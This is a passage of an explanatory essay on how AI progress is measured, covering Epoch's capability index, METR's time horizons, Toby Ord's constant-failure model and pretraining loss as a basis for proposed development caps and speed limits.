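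Vaintrob calls benchmarks like FrontierMath grab bags, and would use them only to rank models roughly or to record milestones. She has fewer concerns about "natural" metrics, which directly estimate a real-world quantity, such as the profit an AI agent makes or how much faster people work with its help. She also trusts "toy" metrics, whose units belong to the activity itself, as Elo ratings do in a game. They are less informative about what we care about, but they don't require anyone to choose a set of questions. Toy metrics still have a milder form of this problem, because the choice of openings changes the rating gaps between chess engines.

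Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks would cancel out their individual distortions of the scale, because the people who design benchmarks tend to make similar choices. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones.

### How the Epoch index works

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks statistically instead of averaging their percentages. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model a single number, based on this formula:

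score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty. The link function σ is the assumed curve that turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score. Epoch uses the logistic curve, so this is the Rasch model with a slope added and whole benchmarks in place of single questions. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

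On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, since 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, since 1 / (1 + e^1) is 0.27. The models are therefore 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

The slopes and difficulties are unknown, so Epoch estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 50%. On a harder benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the latest one 50%. If both slopes are 1, each step is 1 unit, so the latest model is 2 units above the old one. Chess ratings compare players who have never met in much the same way.

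As with Elo ratings, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI originally scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so a point is one-twentieth of the gap between those two models. As with temperatures in Celsius, ratios are meaningful only between gaps, so GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. If Epoch's formula is right, its lead over GPT-5 is 62% of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

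Epoch has little data for such a demanding task. An exam board may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, whereas Epoch has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. Epoch changed its fitting method in 2026, and Barry (2026) reports in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

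### Where the gaps come from

Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that the sizes of the gaps in Epoch's index come from the link function. The table compares the logistic curve with a straight line on a benchmark with a slope of 1.

| Improvement in score | Gain in capability on the logistic curve | Gain on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
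| 27% to 50% | 1 unit | 23 points |
| 50% to 88% | 2 units | 38 points |
| 88% to 95% | 1 unit | 7 points |

The last improvement is as large as the first on the logistic curve, but less than a third as large on the straight line. Epoch's researchers tried both, cutting the line off at 0% and 100%, and each explained between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. In chess, millions of games between mismatched players can show which curve is right, but AI benchmarks provide far less evidence at the extremes, where the curves differ most.

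Lewis considers this a minor problem on its own, because any reasonable curve gives much the same overall picture. Even replacing each model's score with its rank hardly changes the graph, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But that is not very reassuring, because rank is clearly a bad measure of how much models improve. One large upgrade would raise the top rank by one, while a hundred small upgrades that reached the same capability would raise it by a hundred, so the apparent speed of progress would depend on how often companies release models. Lewis's main worry is that the speed of progress on Epoch's index might similarly depend on which benchmarks people create.

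### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI first estimated that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Using data up to September 2026, it later found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and by 6 points a year among other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated speed-up.

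The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which looked for a change of pace on four metrics:

- Epoch's own index
- the logarithm of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index made from several maths benchmarks
- WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools

For each metric, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each one predicted the later ones. Progress sped up on the first three metrics in the list, where two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. The researchers repeated the analysis with scores filled in for the days between releases, so that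 more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

According to Lewis, Epoch's FAQ describes the index as linear in capability, or at least in impressiveness, and Epoch treats a change in the index's trend as a real change in the speed of progress. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index.

Lewis offers another explanation for the speed-up. People design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, and many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these separate models more sharply than the older ones, the same improvement produces a larger rise in score. A model has to gain 1 unit of capability to go from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but only half a unit on one with a slope of 2. If the fitting procedure underestimated the slopes of the newer benchmarks, it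 would make steady progress look like an acceleration.

In principle, the slope of each benchmark's curve can be estimated from models tested on both old and new benchmarks. But old models score near zero on the new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on the old ones, so the comparison relies on the extremes of the curves. It also assumes that the curves differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, Lewis points out, the results only rank the models.

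The new benchmarks may also have changed what the index measures. Reasoning models are especially good at maths and coding, and adding more tests of these subjects gives them more weight in the index's measure of "general capability".

Lewis checked whether the data fit this explanation. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as sharp as the older ones, or about twice as sharp without a step in Epoch's procedure that pulls slopes towards zero. WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. The maths index has only one benchmark from before 2024, with a slope 30–40% below those of the later ones, and its acceleration looked smaller than that of Epoch's main index.

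These checks show only that the explanation is possible. Lewis acknowledges that newer benchmarks could really be sharper, and that the fitting procedure could have correctly allowed for this. Very easy and very hard benchmarks may also seem less sharp than they are, because most of the models tested are recent ones that score near the top or the bottom. He chose the 2024 cutoff for convenience and had to look up some release dates himself. He didn't recalculate the index using only older or only newer benchmarks, because with so little data, noise might hide a real acceleration.

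Epoch explains the WeirdML V2 result differently. It says companies have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions, and there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Epoch also warns that its other three metrics concentrate on programming and maths, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch and Lewis therefore largely agree that the evidence for an acceleration comes from those subjects, but they disagree about whether the acceleration in the index is real.

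An abrupt change of pace is harder to attribute to the scale than a gradual one. Suppose the best score rises by 6 points a year until it reaches 136, and by 14 points a year after that. A smooth rescaling might stretch the scale around 136 by a factor of three. The rates just before and after the break would then be 18 and 42 points a year, so progress would still speed up by a factor of 2.3. Only a rescaling with a kink at 136 could remove the break. Lewis is in effect suggesting that the index has such a kink, where newer benchmarks replace older ones. But if progress sped up gradually, a smooth rescaling could straighten the curve, and Epoch found that several gradually steepening curves fitted nearly as well as the two lines.

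### From GPT-3 to GPT-5

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method behind the index, estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found GPT-5 less of an advance than GPT-4 had been.

The paper suggests two reasons. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so people had already got used to much of the improvement. The estimates for early models were also unreliable, because few benchmark results exist for them. Lewis thinks a simpler explanation is that the gaps result from the formula, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. The current index starts in 2023 and leaves out GPT-3, so it no longer includes this comparison.

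The paper's first reason is plausible, because people judge a new model partly against the last one they used. But it weakens the claim that the index is linear in impressiveness. Either impressions are a fair test of the index, in which case it matched them poorly over the one range where people had a strong view, or the claim that equal gaps are equally impressive needs other evidence.

### How Anthropic and METR used an index in 2026

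Capability indices became important in 2026 because people used them to judge whether AI was speeding up its own development. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) describes Anthropic's own index, AECI, as central to the public version of METR's assessment. Mowshowitz adds that the estimate from the index rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it includes models Anthropic had not released.

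Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion and have only the published graph to examine, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found another pattern that also fitted the points well. In it, the score jumps once with the first Mythos model, Anthropic's largest type, and then grows 1.63 times as fast as before. The two readings lead to different forecasts, because a jump adds to the score only once, while a faster rate keeps adding to it every year.

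The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also roughly doubled their pace. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, which was large-scale training in reasoning. This is a good objection to crediting the acceleration to AI's help with research. The different timing on the same index also makes new benchmarks a less likely explanation for both accelerations.

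Anthropic's and Epoch's indices differ somewhat on recent progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not find a clear explanation, but guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that models carry out on their own, while maths has more influence at the higher end of Epoch's. Todd would pay most attention to Anthropic's, because coding and working independently matter more for automating AI research. That is a sensible reason to prefer Anthropic's index for judging progress towards automated AI research, but it doesn't make it a better measure of general capability.

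Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". One difficulty is finding tasks that are hard enough. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR could therefore say only that the model's time horizon was between 5 and 66 hours.

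A capability index has the same problem near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 units on the logistic curve, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. On a test with 100 questions, one wrongly marked answer can therefore matter about 17 times as much for a model near the top as for one in the middle.

Open-ended work is another problem, because computers can't mark it automatically. METR's update included such work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found that none of the new AI tests designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An index made only from automatically marked benchmarks would miss these weaknesses, even if its formula fitted the scores well.

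### Demands, contests and money

Researchers can also rate the difficulty of questions directly instead of deriving it from models' scores. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), introduced in 2025, rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, each for how much of a particular kind of knowledge or reasoning the question requires. Written descriptions define the levels. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

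This largely solves the problem of the three maths tests. Adding easy problems would raise a model's percentage but not the level at which it starts to fail, so all three tests would show the models gaining one level a year. Separate scales also keep a strength in maths from hiding a weakness elsewhere. But the people who write the descriptions decide what counts as a level, so going from level 2 to 3 needn't be the same improvement as going from 3 to 4.

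Another option is to give models Elo-like ratings, either by treating each question as an opponent or by having models compete with each other, as programmers do in online contests. The ratings can then be read as chances of winning. But Lewis argues that a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests isn't a thousand times better at coding.

He illustrates the difference with two job applicants, Alice and Bob, where Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose her only slightly more often than Bob. If we rated the applicants by who gets the job, Alice's lead would depend on the employer, much as chess rating gaps would shrink if coin tosses decided some of the games.

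Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option. What people will pay for an upgrade measures its worth to them, though not how much capability it adds. Money also has a true zero, and amounts of it can be added. Vaintrob also recommends using willingness to pay, along with data on how widely people use AI, but notes that such measures tend to lag behind the technology. Costs matter too, since an agent may do better when it has more to spend. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham wrote a survey for METR of ways to compare agents at different levels of spending.

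Economic measures also depend on factors other than the models themselves. Lewis notes that as models' time horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the effect of AI on software developers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Developers may have used some of the early benefit to make their work more pleasant instead of faster, and companies need time to build products around a new model. Willingness to pay depends on what competitors charge, so the price of an upgrade can fall while its capability stays the same.

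Extrapolating revenue is no safer than extrapolating ratings. One of Lewis's readers called revenue "a pretty nice number", but observed that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

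## Task length as a measure of ability

METR built its best-known measure on working time, which, like money, is a unit people already use outside AI. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than the person, but its speed doesn't affect its time horizon.

### How METR arrives at a horizon

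Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For times of 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead.

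Each model attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

log-odds of success = slope × (log of horizon − log of task length)

When a task is as long as the model's horizon, the log-odds of success are zero, so the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on 30-minute tasks and 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 mean 80% success, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR estimates the slope from the results, so the 80% horizon isn't always a quarter of the 50% horizon.

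Fitting a separate slope for each model can lower a model's horizon when it succeeds at more tasks, which shouldn't happen with a measure of ability. Lewis points out that if one changes Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its 50% horizon falls by about 25%. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length. Using the same slope for every model should largely prevent this, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it also predicts results on unseen tasks better.

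### Doubling times and the 16-hour limit

In March 2025 METR estimated that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis after enlarging the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubling the number that take people at least eight hours.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
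|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would explain why the recent trend got steeper. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023.

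METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the tasks were becoming too easy. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, but those of earlier models changed less.

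METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. That horizon is near the top of what Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

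### What makes minutes attractive

Task length is measured in units of time, which have a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. The unit also comes from outside the test, just as Thomson based his temperature scale on the work produced by a perfect heat engine. People can understand what a two-hour task is without knowing what a logistic curve is, and employers buy labour by the hour. No other measure of AI progress has all these advantages.

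The length of a task depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at tasks taken from the maintenance of METR's code. A model with a five-hour horizon based on the contractors' times might have a half-hour horizon based on the engineers'. If one group is faster by the same factor on every task, using its times shortens every horizon by that factor but leaves the doubling time the same.

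ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. An error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The ratios between horizons are therefore more trustworthy than their lengths in minutes. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the longest times would be too short, and METR would underestimate the growth of the horizon. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

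Human time also predicts AI success much better for some kinds of work than for others. METR found only a weak connection between the two on video-understanding tasks. In other fields it found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Horizons also don't add up the way working hours do. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because separate people could do them in parallel. An employer might pay the same for those problems as for a single thousand-hour project, but the project requires a model with a far longer horizon.

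### Lewis's case for the logarithm

Lewis accepts that horizons have grown exponentially. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, he argues that ability has probably grown much more steadily, and that the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what people mean by ability than the horizon itself.

He first notes that a graph of the share of METR's tasks that each model completes looks almost the same as a graph of the logarithm of its time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the score, so the exponential growth appears only when one converts the score into minutes.

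This match is weak evidence about ability, though, because it depends on how METR spaced its tasks. Suppose a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. On ten tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 minutes, models with horizons of 100, 200 and 400 minutes score 70%, 80% and 90%. On ten tasks of 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500 minutes, they score 20%, 40% and 80%, so the score doubles with the horizon. METR's task lengths range from seconds to about 30 hours and are spread fairly evenly by ratio, so one would expect a nearly straight line.

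Lewis's next step concerns people. He suggests that the time someone needs for a task rises exponentially with how far its difficulty exceeds their ability:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

A maths PhD student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but he doubts that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. Research on how long people take to answer test questions gives the formula some support. The times spread out evenly when compared as ratios, and a more able person typically finishes in a fixed fraction of a less able person's time.

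The research shows that the regularities are in ratios of response times, but not that ability is a logarithm. This is again the choice between sums and products. If we exponentiate both ability and difficulty, the response times fit just as well, and someone who takes half as long on every task has twice the ability.

A better test is to estimate each task's difficulty without using human times. Nguyen and Fithian estimated it mainly from which of 26 AI models succeeded, and compared it with the logarithm of the human time. The relation was nearly linear, except that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Equal distances on the logarithmic scale therefore aren't always equal steps in difficulty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty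 scale uses log-odds, as Elo ratings do, so its near agreement with the logarithm of time can't show that log-odds are the right measure of ability.

Lewis points out that the horizon rose by 426 minutes from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the 293 minutes that AI had reached in its entire history up to Opus 4.5. If minutes measured amounts of ability, a routine upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to reasoning models, which Lewis considers absurd.

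The size of the gain in this example is uncertain. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's wide range, the gain would be only 25 minutes. At the 80% success rate, the gain is about 40% of Opus 4.5's horizon. But Lewis's point doesn't depend on this pair of models. When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. The horizon also more than doubled from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, at both success rates.

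It is harder to say whether the conclusion is absurd. If a country's income doubles every 25 years, its latest 25 years added as much income as all its earlier history, and economists accept this without concluding that they should measure income in logarithms. Lewis finds the comparison absurd for AI because he already has a view of the size of the steps, and most people probably share it. This shared view is some evidence of what people mean by ability, but it isn't a measurement of ability.

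### Two replies

Lewis considers a possible reply to his own argument, that we may perceive ability logarithmically, roughly as our eyes and ears perceive brightness and loudness. An upgrade that doubled a model's real ability would then feel like one more ordinary step. He answers that people proposed time horizons as an intuitive measure, so it would be strange to dismiss intuition when it counts against them. He adds that an exponential scale would have to apply to people too. Many factors of ten would separate a child learning multiplication from a professional mathematician, and a machine could be a hundred times better than the average person without being close to the best.

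This is a fair answer to anyone who defends minutes as intuitive, but ability may still really span many factors of ten. Physicists could measure the energy from stars and find that magnitudes were logarithms of it. Nobody has a comparable measurement of ability, so neither Lewis nor his opponents can show which of the two scales people's impressions distort.

Judging a model by its economic usefulness avoids the question of what ability really is. That usefulness depends on the value of all the tasks the model can do, so doubling its horizon doesn't necessarily double its usefulness, even if labour costs a fixed amount per hour and a two-hour task is worth twice as much as a one-hour task. Suppose companies spend the same total amount on tasks of one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on. Each doubling of the horizon then opens up an equal amount of paid work, and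 usefulness grows with the logarithm of the horizon. If companies instead spent twice as much on each band as on the one below, usefulness would grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. We can't tell which pattern holds from the hourly wage alone.

Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated these horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index into minutes, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam found that the ratio to OpenAI's figures grew between June and October 2026. If that continues, useful work will grow more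 slowly than the horizon, even if it still grows exponentially.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, the philosopher who pointed out the true zero of exponentiated ratings, offered a simple explanation of what a horizon measures. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work, and one failure ruins the task. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

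chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

A task twice as long as the horizon consists of two stretches, and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, so it succeeds 25% of the time. The table compares this with METR's type of curve for a model with a one-hour horizon, again assuming that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
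|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

The curves give similar chances of success on tasks of up to an hour but very different chances on an eight-hour task. Ord's model also fixes the ratios between horizons, so the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes here, and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds.

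Taken literally, the model doesn't fit the results of repeated attempts. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's earlier estimate, so if it failed at random, six attempts at such a task would all have the same outcome less than 7% of the time.

A small change to the statistical model accounts for this. Suppose each task has many steps, and a fixed share of steps are ones the AI can't do however often it tries. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such a step, so the share of tasks the AI completes still falls as 2^(−t/h), but repeated attempts at the same task mostly give the same result. The failure rate then reflects how common these steps are rather than how often the AI slips at random.

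On either version, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. A model that gets through 99% of one-minute stretches has a horizon of 69 minutes, and one that gets through 99.5% has a horizon of 138 minutes. This makes Lewis's example less strange. If Ord's model holds, Opus 4.5 gets through 99.76% of such stretches and Opus 4.6 gets through 99.90%. The difference would hardly be noticeable in a minute of work, but over a whole day it would determine whether many tasks succeed.

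Error rate might therefore seem to be the real scale underneath. It has a true zero and, on Ord's account, it is what changes when a model improves. But it makes the upgrade look as negligible as minutes make it look enormous:

| Measure | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 426 minutes | 1.5 |
| Logarithm of the horizon | 6.2 doublings | 1.3 doublings | 0.2 |
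| Chance of failing in a given minute | 15.7 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points | 0.009 |

Ord's model explains why the three rows change together, since the horizon is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Which row shows how much better the models became depends on what they are used for. By Ord's formula, the upgrade raises the success rate on ten-minute jobs from 97.7% to 99.0%, on eight-hour jobs from 32% to 63%, and on forty-hour jobs from 0.3% to 10%. A company that gives the models day-long jobs gains far more than one that needs only short answers.

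### The chess counterpart

METR's curve is close to Elo's formula. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, a model with horizon h succeeds on a task of length t with this probability:

chance of success = h / (h + t)

Two chess players with exponentiated ratings a and b divide the points in the same way, with the first player's expected share being a / (a + b). The horizon therefore corresponds to the player's exponentiated rating, the task length to the opponent's, and the logarithm of the horizon to the player's Elo rating. Doubling the horizon corresponds to a gain of 120 Elo points. A different slope would change the number of points but not the correspondence.

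People often plot METR's time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where progress looks like a straight line. On an ordinary axis the same horizons rise more and more steeply, so Felten's question about chess applies here almost unchanged.

Unlike an opponent's exponentiated chess rating, which is calculated from game results, a task's length is measured with a clock. METR's formula could therefore be wrong about how difficulty rises with length, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it is partly wrong. When they let the relation bend between 2 and 30 minutes, their estimates predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better on all 12 measures they used.

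They also calculated each AI model's ability with a version of the Rasch model, which works like an Elo rating with tasks as opponents. After they adjusted the zero and the unit, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart seems to show something very like an Elo rating, though its axis is labelled in minutes.

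Nguyen and Fithian warn that this agreement might not continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen the horizon. If difficulty instead rose steeply with length, the horizon could almost stop growing while models kept improving at the same rate on the Elo-like scale.

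## Prediction error and limits on AI development

Time horizons and capability indices depend on tasks that are hard enough for the latest models, and METR is running short of them. Pretraining loss needs only text that a model hasn't seen. It is the model's average error in predicting that text after pretraining, the first of two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results.

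Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over every token in the text:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

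If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. The loss is their average, 1.07, and the perplexity is 2.9, the same as if the model had guessed among 2.9 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, just as the exponentiated chess rating is an exponential of the Elo rating, but lower perplexity is better.

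Unlike chess ratings, loss has a good reason for using the logarithm. A model can be used to compress text, and the better it predicts the text, the smaller the file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor. A million tokens take about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76. File sizes add up, so losses add up in a way that perplexities don't. But this is a fact about information in the text, and showing that ability adds up in the same way would take a further argument.

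The table uses Pachocki's published losses, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right token.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
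| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The choice between loss and perplexity barely matters over this range. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 makes up 35% of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model when measured in loss, and 37% in perplexity. Exponentiating chess ratings stretches their range enormously, but an exponential curve is almost straight between losses of 0.76 and 0.99.

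### An unknown floor

No model can reduce its loss to zero, because text contains choices that nobody could predict, such as the name a programmer gives a variable. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data. Pachocki named this as one of four difficulties with using the measure, according to an assessment from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

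OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, so the floor is presumably lower. The table shows what share of the remaining avoidable loss each improvement would remove at several possible floors.

| Floor | From 0.99 to 0.91 | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.30 | 12% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 24% | 58% | 64% |

With a floor of zero, the improvement from 0.76 to 0.69 would be a little over half as large as the one from 0.91 to 0.76. With the same past losses but a floor of 0.65, the later improvement would be the larger of the two, and models would be close to the limit of what they can learn from pretraining on such data.

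### Caps and speed limits

Pachocki published the losses in November 2026 to support a proposal for slowing AI development. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until people were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, lists his reasons for choosing loss: it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as benchmarks do, may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

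Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in a comment reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Felten also called Elo ratings natural. Calling perplexity a natural metric for limits requires stronger assumptions for some kinds of limit than for others.

A cap forbids developers from training a model whose loss is below some level. A cap of 0.70 in loss is equivalent to a cap of 2.01 in perplexity, since both forbid the same models. The same is true of any other rescaling that preserves the models' order. A cap therefore needs only an ordinal scale, provided that models with lower loss are more capable.

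A speed limit would instead restrict how far the loss can fall in a year. Suppose the best model today has a loss of 0.76, and regulators accept a fall to 0.71 in the first year. They then want to allow the same amount of progress every year.

| Meaning of "the same amount" | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fall in loss | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Same fall in perplexity | 0.710 | 0.657 | 0.602 |
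| Same share of the loss above a floor of 0.50 | 0.710 | 0.670 | 0.637 |
| Same share of the loss above a floor of 0.65 | 0.710 | 0.683 | 0.668 |

By the third year, these rules allow quite different models. If prediction error cannot fall below 0.65, the rule in the top row no longer restricts anyone, because no model could reach its limit of 0.61. A speed limit works only if equal intervals on the scale mean equal progress, so it has all the difficulties that Felten had with chess.

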